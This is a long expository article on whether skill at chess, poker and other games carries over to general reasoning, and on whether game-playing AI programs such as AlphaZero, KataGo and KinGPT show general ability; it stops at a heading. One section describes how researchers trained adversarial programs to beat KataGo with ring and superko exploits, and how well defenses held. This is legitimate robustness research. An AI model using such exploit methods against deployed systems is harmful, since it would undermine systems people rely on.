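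Beginners seem to depend on patterns too. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues tested 51 university students with six to 24 months of basic chess training. The best predictor of a student's chess rating was how accurately they could rebuild real positions after five seconds, which explained 35% of the differences in rating. Planning ability and mental flexibility did not predict the ratings, and neither did working memory once the researchers took memory for positions into account.

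The ratings were estimates from a short set of chess puzzles, which may reward pattern recognition more than a full game does. The study also can't show that learning patterns made the students better. But if learning patterns did make them better, then even in their first two years, players improve largely by learning things useful only in chess. That would help explain why school chess lessons did so little for mathematics.

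### The same problem without the basketball

In the experiments with chess and poker players, the laboratory game was never quite the same as the expert's own game. Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016), in *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, avoided this weakness by giving professionals the same problem in two forms. Their subjects were writers, analysts, commentators and executives who predicted basketball playoffs for the sports network ESPN.

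A playoff series has at most seven games, and the first team to win four advances. The forecasters estimated a team's chance of winning each game and then its chance of winning the series. If the games are independent, the seven single-game chances determine the chance of winning the series. For example, a team with a 65% chance in each of its four home games and a 45% chance in each of its three away games has a 64.1% chance of winning the series. A forecaster who gives those single-game estimates but a series estimate of 60% is off by 4.1 percentage points. The professionals were off by 6.8 points on average, compared with 12.9 for readers of an ESPN basketball blog.

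Six months after the 2015 playoffs, the same ESPN editor sent the professionals a problem about seven jars, each containing 100 black and red marbles. The 44 professionals who took part estimated how likely someone drawing one marble from each jar would be to get at least four black ones. A jar with 65 black marbles is equivalent to a game that the team has a 65% chance of winning. Green and colleagues filled each person's jars to match the chances that person had earlier given for a real series.

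Their average error doubled, from 6.6 points on the matching basketball series to 13.5 on the jars. They would have done better by giving the percentage of black marbles in the first jar. The forecasters who were most consistent about basketball were hardly any better than the others at the jars (correlation 0.08).

In the last problem, every jar had 95 black marbles. The chance of drawing at least four black marbles in seven draws is 99.98%, but 60% of the professionals answered 95%. They evidently had not learned how chances combine over seven games. More likely, they had a good intuition for single games and a separate one for series, and experience had made the two consistent.

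Part of the drop may have a different cause. A forecaster who feels that a team has about a 65% chance of winning the series can choose figures for the single games that seem to fit, but the marbles in a jar are fixed. Green and colleagues accept that producing the numbers oneself may help. They doubt that carelessness explains the drop, since the professionals typically spent almost two minutes on each page and improved as they went along. The professionals also had some hint of the connection, because the editor had told them that the exercise was meant to improve playoff forecasting.

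### Could practice train something more general?

The belief that chess lessons strengthen memory and concentration in general is compatible with common-elements theory, because chess and mathematics both use working memory. The disagreement is over whether practice enlarges a player's working memory, which would help her wherever she needed it, or only gives her chunks. Chunks would reduce the working memory she needs for chess without increasing what she has for other tasks.

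Some experiments support the rival view. Taatgen mentions a 2008 study by Jaeggi and colleagues in which training on the *n*-back memory task improved scores on a reasoning test, and a 2009 study in which practice at switching between tasks improved both memory and reasoning. But several attempts to repeat the 2008 result failed, and a large study in 2010 found no transfer. The pooled experiments described earlier also found almost no gain in general ability when the control group was active.

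Gobet and Campitelli describe a 1979 study in which researchers randomly assigned 90 teenagers in Zaire to a year of chess classes or to a control class. The chess group did better afterwards in numerical and verbal ability. The study ran longer than most school trials, so the result deserves some weight. But the researchers gave 18 different tests, so a few of the differences could be due to chance, and it's hard to see why chess would improve verbal ability.

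People who think such skills carry over to other thinking also point out that training changes the brain. Sala and Gobet reply that studies of chess, music and video games have found such changes without any improvement on general mental tests. The changes probably reflect the trained skill itself, since the brain has to change to store 100,000 chess patterns.

Some research on action video games is based on the learning-to-learn hypothesis, a subtler version of the rival view. The hypothesis is that practice makes people learn new tasks faster, even if they do no better on the first attempt. An experiment that gives each test only once after training could miss this benefit.

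In a 1908 experiment recounted in *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*, Charles Judd had boys throw darts at an underwater target, which looked out of place because water bends light. He had explained this to half of them, and at first it made no difference. When he changed the depth of the water, the boys who knew the principle adapted better. Their advantage came from an explanation rather than extra practice, so the experiment is better evidence that teaching principles helps skill carry over than that playing games does.

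Green and colleagues tested the speed of learning more directly. They gave the jar problems to 124 people recruited online and set the pay so that this group started out about as accurate as the professionals. In a draft from February 2016, Green and colleagues reported that the professionals then improved faster. The fuller analysis in the September version supports this for only one of the two questions:

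- Both groups began with an average error of 15 points in the chance of drawing at least four black marbles. Between the first two problems and the next two, the professionals' error fell by 4.1 points and the other group's by 1.7. A difference this small could easily be chance (p = 0.27).
- The other question asked which color would be the first to reach four marbles, and at which jar. The professionals' share of correct answers rose from 35% to 56%, while the other group stayed at about 36%. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

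The abstract of Green and colleagues' 2019 study mentioned only the fall in performance. The evidence for faster learning is thin. It comes from 31 professionals who completed all the problems, and they may have differed from the online group in other ways. They took longer over the task, and more of them gave a nearly correct answer to the problem with 95 black marbles, so they may simply have known more statistics.

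Even if the professionals learned faster, the problem had the same structure as their daily work. They may have needed a few attempts before their old skill became useful. To show that expertise makes people better learners in general, researchers would have to teach experts something unrelated to their field and compare their progress with that of equally able beginners.

### Where skill should carry over

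Common-elements theory predicts that a game will help with another task when the two share a procedure. Chess players who solved the race to 100 could reason back from the end, as they do from a checkmate. The procedure has to be nearly the same, though. According to the National Research Council, people who learned to work out what code in the programming language LISP does became better at reading other LISP code but not at writing it.

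Skill often fails to carry over even when two tasks share a procedure, because people may not notice that it applies, as with the disguised Tower of Hanoi. In another experiment, by Gick and Holyoak, people read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that take different roads. They then had to work out how a surgeon could destroy a tumor with radiation without burning the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak beams at the tumor from different directions, but few people saw the connection without a hint.

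Playing a game gives little practice at noticing when a skill applies. A chess player never has to decide whether chess tactics apply to a position, since they always do. The National Research Council cites Charney and Reder's argument that recognizing when to use a procedure is a separate skill, and that people don't acquire it if their training always makes the choice obvious.

People can occasionally reuse a skill without noticing. In a 2011 study by Day and Goldstone that Taatgen describes, people who had learned to control a ball swinging between two elastic bands did better at stabilizing the population of a city, apparently without consciously comparing the two. Both tasks depended on the same principle, so this result also fits the theory.

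The theory predicts that a chess master's knowledge of openings, pawn structures and mating patterns will give her little advantage in a salary negotiation. Her habit of asking how the other side will reply might help, if she thinks to use it. A poker player should have more to draw on, provided she can recognize a bluff outside a card game.

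## What does a person's game skill reveal about their general ability?

A person's chess rating can indicate how well they reason even if playing chess hasn't improved their reasoning. For instance, good reasoners may be more likely to take up the game and excel at it. How much a rating indicates depends on how closely chess skill and general ability are related, which researchers have measured by comparing players with non-players and strong players with weaker ones.

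### Players and non-players

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on mental tests, or about seven points on an IQ scale. *Checking the academic selection argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) pooled seven studies with 485 people, ranging from primary school children to grandmasters, and found a gap of 0.49 SD (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.72). With a gap that size, a randomly chosen player would outscore a randomly chosen non-player about 64% of the time.

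Differences in education don't seem to explain most of this gap. Six of the seven studies compared people with similar amounts of schooling, and excluding the seventh, the gap was still 0.38 SD (0.10 to 0.66).

Entrance tests can't explain the gap either. The psychologist Anders Ericsson had argued that experts in many fields have high test scores only because universities select students by test scores before training them. Chess clubs let anyone join, so they don't select players this way. Players may still select themselves by taking up chess if they find it easy and giving it up if they don't.

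### Strong players and weaker players

An employer who knows that an applicant plays chess may want to know whether a high rating is further evidence of general ability. Answering that requires a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two measures have no tendency to rise or fall together. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, pooled 19 studies of 1,779 people.

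| Ability | Correlation with chess skill | Share of differences in chess skill |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0.24 | 6% |
| Short-term and working memory | 0.25 | 6% |
| Processing speed | 0.24 | 6% |
| Acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary | 0.22 | 5% |
| Average of these four | 0.24 | 6% |
| Full IQ test | 0.10 | 1% |

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) later published a correction because they had misapplied a formula that adjusts for several results from the same people. The average correlation fell only slightly, to 0.22. The links with reasoning and memory remained statistically significant, but those with speed and acquired knowledge did not.

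The low figure for full IQ tests is probably due to one unusual result. It is an average of six correlations, one of which was −0.51 in a group of elite young players. Without that group, the average was 0.24, similar to the correlations for the separate abilities.

When Burgoyne and colleagues sorted the tests by content instead, numerical ability correlated most strongly with chess skill (0.35), followed by verbal ability (0.19). Visual and spatial ability had the weakest correlation (0.13), although chess players have to picture positions that aren't on the board yet.

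### Where the link comes from

The controlled studies make it unlikely that chess training explains much of the link between chess skill and general ability. Selection is a better explanation, since able people may be more likely to start playing, improve quickly and keep playing.

Chess skill and test scores may also have a common cause. A child whose parents value intellectual hobbies may get both a chess set and plenty of help with schoolwork. A patient child may persist with hard chess problems and hard test questions, and do well at both.

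Someone who only wants to predict a test score from chess skill doesn't need to know why the two are linked, as long as the same cause is at work in the people being judged. That condition can fail. In Armenia, for example, chess lessons are compulsory in primary school, so a teacher learns nothing about a pupil's reasoning from the fact that the pupil can play, but may learn something from how well the pupil plays. Similarly, a link that depends on which people choose to play chess may not hold across AI models.

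### Beginners and masters

Chess skill predicts reasoning better among beginners than among experts. The correlation with fluid reasoning was 0.32 in groups without official chess ratings and 0.14 in groups with them. It was 0.32 among young people and 0.11 among adults. In groups with an average rating of 2,000 or more, roughly the level researchers call expert, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

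Ericsson's explanation is that practice gradually replaces general ability. A beginner has to work out what each move would do, while a master recognizes most of the position. This fits the research on chunks, and Burgoyne and colleagues say their results give it some support. But they suggest the effect may depend on the task, since a musician sight-reading a score has less chance to get around the limits of her memory. They also note that in ordinary jobs, general ability predicts performance about as well among experienced workers as among new ones.

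Part of the drop is a statistical effect called range restriction. Height is a useful guide to basketball ability among adults in general, but much less so among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. Studies of chess experts have the same problem. *Restricting range restricts conclusions* (Vaci, Gula and Bilalić, 2014) points out that experts by definition all come from the upper part of the range of skill.

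A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be in a more varied group. If *r* is the correlation in the narrow group and *u* is the SD of the wider group divided by that of the narrow one, then:

correlation in the wider group = *ur* ÷ √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

The rated groups in the meta-analysis had an average SD of 148 rating points, compared with 200 for the rating system as a whole, so *u* is 1.35. This raises the correlation from 0.14 to about 0.19, still well short of 0.32. If the wider group also included casual players and had an SD of 400 points, the formula would give 0.36. That figure is much less trustworthy, because the formula assumes that an extra 100 rating points goes with the same gain in reasoning at every level, which Ericsson disputes.

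The comparison between beginners and experts has other problems. All the adults had ratings and most of the young people didn't, so nobody can separate the effect of skill from the effect of age. Researchers also measured rated players' skill by their results against real opponents, but used a written test, such as choosing the best move in a position, for nearly all the others. Scores on one written test may correlate with scores on another partly because some people are good at taking tests.

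Selection can even make the correlation negative among the very best players. A player with only average reasoning must have made up for it in some other way to reach the top, perhaps with much more practice. An elite group may therefore contain good reasoners who practised a moderate amount and average reasoners who practised far more. If the average reasoners end up slightly stronger, the correlation in that group is negative, even though reasoning helped everyone. This might explain the correlation of −0.51 among the elite young players, but a small group can also produce an extreme result by chance.

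### What one person's rating is worth

We can use the correlation between game skill and general ability to predict one person's general ability. If the correlation is *r* and she is *z* standard deviations above average at the game, the best guess is that she is *r* × *z* standard deviations above average in general ability. The spread of possible scores around that guess is √(1 − *r*²) times the spread in the whole population.

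A chess player whose skill is two standard deviations (SD) above the average player's is stronger than about 98% of players. With a correlation of 0.24 between skill and general ability, her expected ability is 0.24 × 2 = 0.48 SD above the average player's. On an IQ-style scale where the average player scores 100 and the SD is 15, her expected score is about 107.

Knowing about her chess reduces the spread of her likely scores from 15 points to 14.6, a factor of √(1 − 0.24²) = 0.97. Before hearing about it, an observer could be 95% sure that her score was between 71 and 129. Afterwards the range is 79 to 136, which is seven points higher but hardly any narrower. There is still a 31% chance that she is below average.

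The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. For comparison, the last row uses Raven's matrices, a reasoning test with abstract patterns. According to Sala and colleagues, it correlates at about 0.80 with full IQ.

| Where she is two SD above average | Correlation | Expected score | 95% range | Chance of being above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, among rated players | 0.14 | 104 | 75 to 133 | 61% |
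| Chess, all players | 0.24 | 107 | 79 to 136 | 69% |
| Chess, among unrated players | 0.32 | 110 | 82 to 137 | 75% |
| Raven's matrices | 0.80 | 124 | 106 to 142 | over 99% |

An employer who wants to know how well an applicant reasons would learn far more from a reasoning test than from her chess rating.

In the five studies that reported full IQ, chess players averaged 120.5, so a player two standard deviations stronger than the average player in those studies would be expected to score about 128. Only seven of the 28 points above the population average of 100 are related to her skill. The rest reflect the high average IQ of the groups researchers tested, which may well be better educated than most people who play chess.

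The same weak correlation predicts a group's average more precisely than one person's score, because individual differences average out. For 100 players, all two SD above average at chess, the expected average is still 107, but the margin of error is only about three points. A chess tournament would therefore be a sensible place to find a group of fairly good reasoners, but the players' chess skill wouldn't be enough to decide which of them to hire.

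### Tests that resemble chess

The link may be closer for tests that involve the same steps as chess. In *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić chose two tests for this reason. One was the Tower of London, a puzzle in which a person plans how to move three balls between three pegs to reach a given arrangement, which requires looking ahead, as chess does. The other was the cognitive reflection test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Chess players also have to resist the first move that comes to mind when a better one is available.

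Campitelli and colleagues compared 25 Argentine players, who had an average rating of 2,405 and included seven grandmasters, with 25 second-year psychology students of similar age. They also asked both groups to choose between money now and more money later, such as $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month, and between sure amounts and gambles. The Bayes factor in the table is the probability of the results if the groups differ, divided by their probability if the groups don't.

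| | Chess players | Students | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of London problems solved | 98% | 72% | 96 |
| Cognitive reflection problems solved | 69% | 25% | 1,115 |
| Chose the later, larger payment | 49% | 24% | 901 |
| Gambled when the gamble was worth more than a sure gain | 59% | 40% | 4.5 |
| Gambled when the gamble was worth less than a sure gain | 18% | 22% | 0.4 |
| Gambled when the gamble was worse than a sure loss | 28% | 44% | 1.5 |

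The first three differences are large. The evidence for a difference on risk is weak, and for gambles worth less on average than a sure gain, it slightly favors no difference. Even the chess players turned down about two in five of the gambles that were worth taking on average, such as a 90% chance of $5,000 instead of $1,000 for certain.

The gap was 1.23 standard deviations (SD) for the Tower of London and 1.54 SD for cognitive reflection. Sala and colleagues had already included both results in their average of 0.49 SD, so the study doesn't add new support for that average. Of the 19 results they averaged, cognitive reflection was the largest and the Tower of London was the third largest. The study suggests that strong players have a bigger advantage on tasks that call for the same kind of thinking as chess, roughly as common-elements theory would predict.

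Other differences between the groups could have produced gaps this large. The players were among the best in their field, while the students were studying psychology and had no special reason to be good at planning puzzles or arithmetic. Campitelli and colleagues didn't measure general intelligence. The players were paid the equivalent of about $12 and the students got course credit, so the two groups may not have tried equally hard. If the students were poorer, they might also have preferred $3,400 now because they needed the money rather than because they were less patient.

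Earlier studies using the Tower of London show that effort may matter a lot. In 2006, Unterrainer and colleagues found that chess players beat non-players by 0.72 SD, but the players also spent much longer planning, so they may have been more motivated. In 2011 the same team limited the planning time, and the gap shrank to 0.25 SD, which could easily be chance. This second experiment isn't conclusive, because the team also matched the groups on general intelligence, and because a time limit may keep good planners from planning. Campitelli and colleagues didn't record how long people took, so they can't tell whether their players planned better or only for longer.

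None of these tasks has an opponent. A person who solves every Tower of London problem has shown that she can plan when nobody is trying to stop her, which is part of strategic ability. But in the guessing game, where players had to predict other people, the chess players did about as well as anyone else. Good results on the planning puzzle aren't evidence that they would have done better in that game.

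### A strategy game as a test for managers

*Civilization* is closer to the strategic situations that employers care about. Each player leads a people from ancient times onwards, building cities, developing technology, and trading or fighting with rivals. For *Good gamers, good managers?*, Simons, Wohlgenannt and colleagues (2020) had 40 business students play it against each other. They report that the students with high scores were also better at problem-solving and at organizing and planning. An earlier paper on the project, *Do Good Gamers Make Good Students?* by Simons, Weinmann and colleagues, found that game scores were also positively correlated with academic performance.

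This is evidence for predictive value but not for far transfer, because nobody trained the students to see whether they would improve. It is also imprecise, since with 40 people even a correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.6. The students' previous experience with such games could also affect their scores without making them better organizers.

Players' behavior during the game may be more useful than their final scores. Simons and colleagues took a preliminary look at players' interactions and chat messages. So far, they have only proposed that an employer could use such records to assess skills and personality without a formal test. For example, an employer choosing a team leader might want to know how a candidate treats allies who are no longer useful.

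None of this shows that good players make good managers. Simons and colleagues said in the earlier paper they had no data on job performance yet, and a student who plans well in an exercise may still run a department badly.

By a rough calculation, the link between skill at *Civilization* and job performance could be small. Suppose that skill at the game is related to general ability about as closely as chess skill is (a correlation of 0.24), and that it predicts job performance only because general ability does. Sala and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.53 for the correlation between general intelligence and job performance. The correlation between game skill and job performance would then be 0.24 × 0.53, or about 0.13, which would account for less than 2% of the variation in managers' performance. Researchers would need more than 450 managers to detect a correlation of that size reliably.

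The link could be stronger if the game also measures something that intelligence tests miss, such as skill at dealing with rivals. To find out, researchers could have several hundred new managers play the game, take a standard reasoning test, and report how much they had played before. The firm would have to hire without looking at the game scores, because hiring only good players would restrict the range of scores and hide part of the link. A few years later, supervisors who had never seen the scores would rate the managers' work. If adding the game scores predicted those ratings better than the reasoning test and previous play alone, and did so again at another firm, employers would have a good reason to use the game scores.

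## Can a program built for one game do anything strategic outside it?

A person has many abilities, and her chess rating can hint at the others. A specialist game program (one built or trained to play one game or a fixed set of games) may have no abilities outside those games. Yet the researchers who wrote the early chess programs hoped to learn from them how people think in general.

### Early hopes for chess

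In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a chess program called NSS. In 1958 they suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thought. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon*, Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

John McCarthy, another pioneer of AI, compared chess with the fruit fly. Geneticists study fruit flies because they are cheap and breed quickly, and many of the findings apply to other animals. Chess has simple rules and a clear result, so it seemed just as convenient for studying thought. It was reasonable at the time to hope that findings from chess would apply to other thinking, since every strong chess player had been a person who could also hold a conversation and plan a journey.

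Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted, but came no closer to general thought. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Deep Blue and its successors worked. People chose the features of a position that mattered, such as pawn structure and the safety of the king, and gave each one a weight. The program then searched through a vast number of positions for the move that led to the best total. People could not use any of this for another problem without a lot of work. McCarthy later wrote that chess programs capture some of the human ability to play chess, but that they depend on the small number of lines of play that need to be followed.

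### How an AlphaZero-type program works

AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues built, has no chess knowledge written in by hand except the rules. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means training by rewarding outcomes, and its opponent is itself (self-play). It has four parts:

1. The board encoding turns a position into a stack of grids of numbers. One grid might mark the squares with white pawns, for example, and another those with black knights.
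2. A neural network takes in these grids and produces a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).
3. A tree search looks ahead from the position. It favors moves that the network rates highly and moves it has not tried much yet, and it uses the values of the positions it reaches to revise its opinion of the first move. The program then usually plays the move it explored most.
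4. In self-play, the program chooses the moves for both sides this way and uses the finished games to train the network.

Training adjusts the network to reduce this error:

error = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + a small penalty for large weights

Here *z* is the result of the game (1, 0 or −1) and *v* is the value the network gave the position. If the player lost, the first term is 2.56 for a value of 0.6 but only 0.25 for a value of −0.5. In the second term, *p* is the probability the network gave each move and *π* is the share of the search that went to it. If the network gave a move 10% but 60% of the search went to it, training raises the 10%. The network gradually learns to predict what the search would find, and a better network improves the next search.

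AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program of the older kind, after four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. It won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network focused the search on promising moves, much as stored chunks do for a human master.

The chess version of AlphaZero could not negotiate a salary. The grids it takes as input have no place for an employer's offer, and its list of possible moves doesn't include asking for more money. Its search requires rules that determine exactly what situation follows each move, and nobody can write such rules for an employer's replies. The search is also designed for an opponent who chooses moves as the program does and wants the opposite result, while an employer and an applicant both want to reach a deal.

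Changing a rule causes a smaller version of the same problem. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) examines nine small changes to chess, such as a ban on castling. In one variant, pawns can advance only one square at a time. In an example from that variant, Black moves a knight to a square where, in ordinary chess, White could attack two knights at once by advancing a pawn two squares. Under the new rule the pawn can't get there in one move, so the knight is safe.

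An engineer could put the new rule into AlphaZero's search. But there is no way to explain the change to the network, and its initial evaluations of moves would still come from ordinary chess, so it would probably keep giving the knight move a low rating until it had played many new games. Tomašev and colleagues trained a new network from scratch for every variant. Human players can read the new rule and start playing without relearning chess, as the grandmasters Luke McShane and Gawain Jones did when they played a match without castling in December 2019.

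### A general method and a general player

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the training method. Silver and colleagues used the same network design and nearly the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and beat a leading program at each. According to Tomašev and colleagues, other researchers have since extended the method to Atari video games and applied it to a problem in quantum physics.

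Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so the copy that beat Stockfish at chess could not play Go. The statement "AlphaZero mastered three games" therefore describes three specialists rather than one player who learned all three games.

Every copy also started from random settings, so the experiment can't show whether training at chess would have helped a network learn shogi, which would be the machine equivalent of transfer. It does show that engineers can reuse the method wherever they can supply the rules and a score. That is valuable, but as with the Stratego program Ataraxos, the result is about what engineers can build next.

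### How weak players beat KataGo

Even within its own game, a specialist program can have weaknesses that don't show in its results. KataGo, a free Go program trained much like AlphaZero, is far stronger than any human in normal play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it.

The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could not see or change the network's internal settings, and in the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

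The first attacker exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass. It left a few stones in KataGo's territory that a human would consider as good as captured. KataGo passed without removing them, and under the computer rules used, that territory then didn't count. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

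The researchers then trained a second attacker against the repaired version of KataGo. A Go player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The project page *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's stones from outside. KataGo's stones form a ring, with the attacker's stones inside and outside it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't detect the danger, and it often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the attacker captures the ring.

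A visit is roughly one position that the program looks at before making a move. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, but the ring attack beat it in 97% of games. With ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacker is a bad Go player. It loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats everyone else. People can also use the trick without a computer's help. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of his games against a top KataGo program online. He even won after giving it a head start of nine stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

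### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that a small share of games started from positions with rings. This soon stopped the original attacker. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the new version.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two more defenses. In one, an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the team built a new Go program around a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, in case the older design caused the weakness. The table shows how often newly trained ring attackers won.

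| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

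We can't rank the defenses by these figures, because some attackers had much more training than others. The defenses did make attacks harder. For example, one new attacker beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack took few resources, but they could not find a defense that held against an attacker trained to get around it.

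KataGo has changed since the attacks in the table. In August 2026 the analysis service AI Sensei announced in *Transformers are here* that KataGo had moved to a transformer design and misread complicated fights less often. The new version may well be harder to beat, but the result for the earlier transformer program is a reason not to assume that the design alone has solved the problem.

A human also beat KataGo in a match in July 2026, but the terms favored him, so the result is not evidence that humans have caught up with KataGo in normal play. The Korean journalist 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two games out of three. According to a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game, while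 KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won that game by protecting his early lead.

### Strength and understanding

KataGo's win rate measures how well it does against opponents who play more or less normally, not which general principles it has learned. The rule for capturing a ring is the same as for any other group, and Tseng and colleagues say people can easily teach novices to defend against the attack. KataGo had trained on many rings but still failed when their size or surroundings changed.

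In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, Wu suggested that the cause is that rings are rare in self-play. KataGo gets plenty of practice at fights between large groups, but too little of what it learns from them carries over to rings. Another discussion, *Go has been un-solved*, includes a guess that the network may instead learn a shortcut for counting the empty points next to a group. If the shortcut works in more than 99.9% of positions, training creates little pressure to replace it with a correct method.

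Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. It involves superko, Go's rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule then stops it from capturing one back. KataGo's network receives information about the rule as input, but Wu found that its predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the rule was in force. A network may therefore learn to ignore a rule even when its input includes information about it.

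Something similar happens on boards much larger than the standard 19 by 19. In KataGo's release notes for April 2025, *New Training Data Gen, Metal Support, Many Bugfixes*, the developers warn that the default networks play "extremely poorly and nonsensically" on boards well above 25 by 25, and they direct users to a network trained for large boards.

The attacks were arguably unfair, because nobody can make a frozen copy of a human professional and practise against it until a weakness appears. If someone could, professionals might have strange weaknesses too. This is a good reason not to conclude that KataGo understands nothing about Go. But the unfairness doesn't explain why the program kept making mistakes that even a novice can learn to avoid, or why people could exploit them by hand. A human professional who lost to a ring would also be on guard in the next game, whereas KataGo's network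 doesn't change between games.

Neither KataGo nor the program trained to attack it learned to size up a new opponent, which a negotiator has to do. KataGo learned by playing an opponent just like itself, so it had little practice against anyone who plays oddly. The attacker learned to exploit an opponent unlike itself, but it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies, and the skill worked mainly on KataGo. It won only 6.1% of games against one other strong Go program and 3.5% against another.

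### A small model with a high puzzle score

Language models can at least read about a salary negotiation or a new rule. Some researchers have trained them on chess and taken high puzzle scores as evidence that they understand the game. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested this inference by building a model that could do nothing except solve chess puzzles.

The model, KinGPT, has 25 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), less than a hundredth as many as the models it competed with. It reads a position as a string of characters and writes a move. Tang trained one version on 13.3 million puzzle positions, one on 54,681 positions from games between chess engines, and one on both. The test used 300 puzzles, with 600 positions in all, in which the player can force checkmate in one, two or three moves. ChessGPT is RedPajama, a general language model, with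 further training on chess games, puzzles and websites.

| Model | Parameters | Positions answered correctly | Puzzles solved completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, puzzles and games | 25 million | 84.6% | 74.5% |
| KinGPT, puzzles only | 25 million | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| KinGPT, games only | 25 million | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| ChessGPT, base version | 3 billion | 27.9% | 16.1% |
| ChessGPT, chat version | 3 billion | 21.3% | 10.9% |
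| RedPajama | 3 billion | 1.2% | 1.1% |

KinGPT also did better than C1-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it moves. Across 20 types of puzzle, KinGPT found the right first move 70.3% of the time and C1-4B 53.6%. This comparison is less exact because C1-4B's developers had not published their puzzles, so Tang had to draw a new sample of the same types.

If puzzle scores measured reasoning, KinGPT would rank above all these models, although it can't answer a question in English. Its score predicts nothing outside chess puzzles. The same score would mean more for a person, because people don't learn from 13 million puzzles and their skill at chess is at least weakly linked to reasoning.

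Tang concludes that the larger models' results are mostly pattern-matching too. KinGPT's score alone can't establish that. A pocket calculator beats most students at arithmetic, but that doesn't show the students don't understand it. Changing the question slightly gives better evidence. ChessGPT's developers reported that its accuracy rose from 26.5% to 71.4% when the question included how many moves away checkmate was. On Tang's puzzles, the same hint raised it only from 27.9% to 30.5%. A model that worked out its answers from the rules should give more consistent results, though the two sets of puzzles may also have differed in difficulty.

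KinGPT learned patterns that work in new positions, as human players do, so "memorization" isn't quite the right word for what it does, either. Tang removed the test positions from its training data, and it still made legal moves 99.5% of the time and usually found the best one. The patterns may be narrow, since the version trained only on games solved hardly any puzzles. But that version was trained on about 1/240 as many positions and made legal moves only 28% of the time, so it may just have had too little training.

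Help from other software can also inflate a score. Tang let RedPajama try up to ten times, with a chess engine rejecting its wrong answers. After a wrong answer, the model received a list of legal moves. Its accuracy rose from 1.2% to 21.2%, and Tang presents the method as a way to avoid the expense of training on chess. But a player who picked ten different moves at random from a list of 40 would find a single correct move a quarter of the time, so the improvement needn't involve any reasoning about chess.

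A more informative test would state a new rule in plain words, such as a ban on moving pawns two squares, and use puzzles whose answers change under that rule. A model that only recognizes patterns from ordinary chess would tend to give the old answers. KinGPT could not take this test because it cannot process written instructions.

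## Does training a language model on games improve its other abilities?

KinGPT could only solve chess puzzles, so it had no other abilities for training to improve. A general language model can already answer questions about mathematics, science or law, so researchers can test it, train it on a game and test it again, much as psychologists did with schoolchildren and chess. Several teams have done this since 2025, and some report large gains.

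### Self-play on three small games

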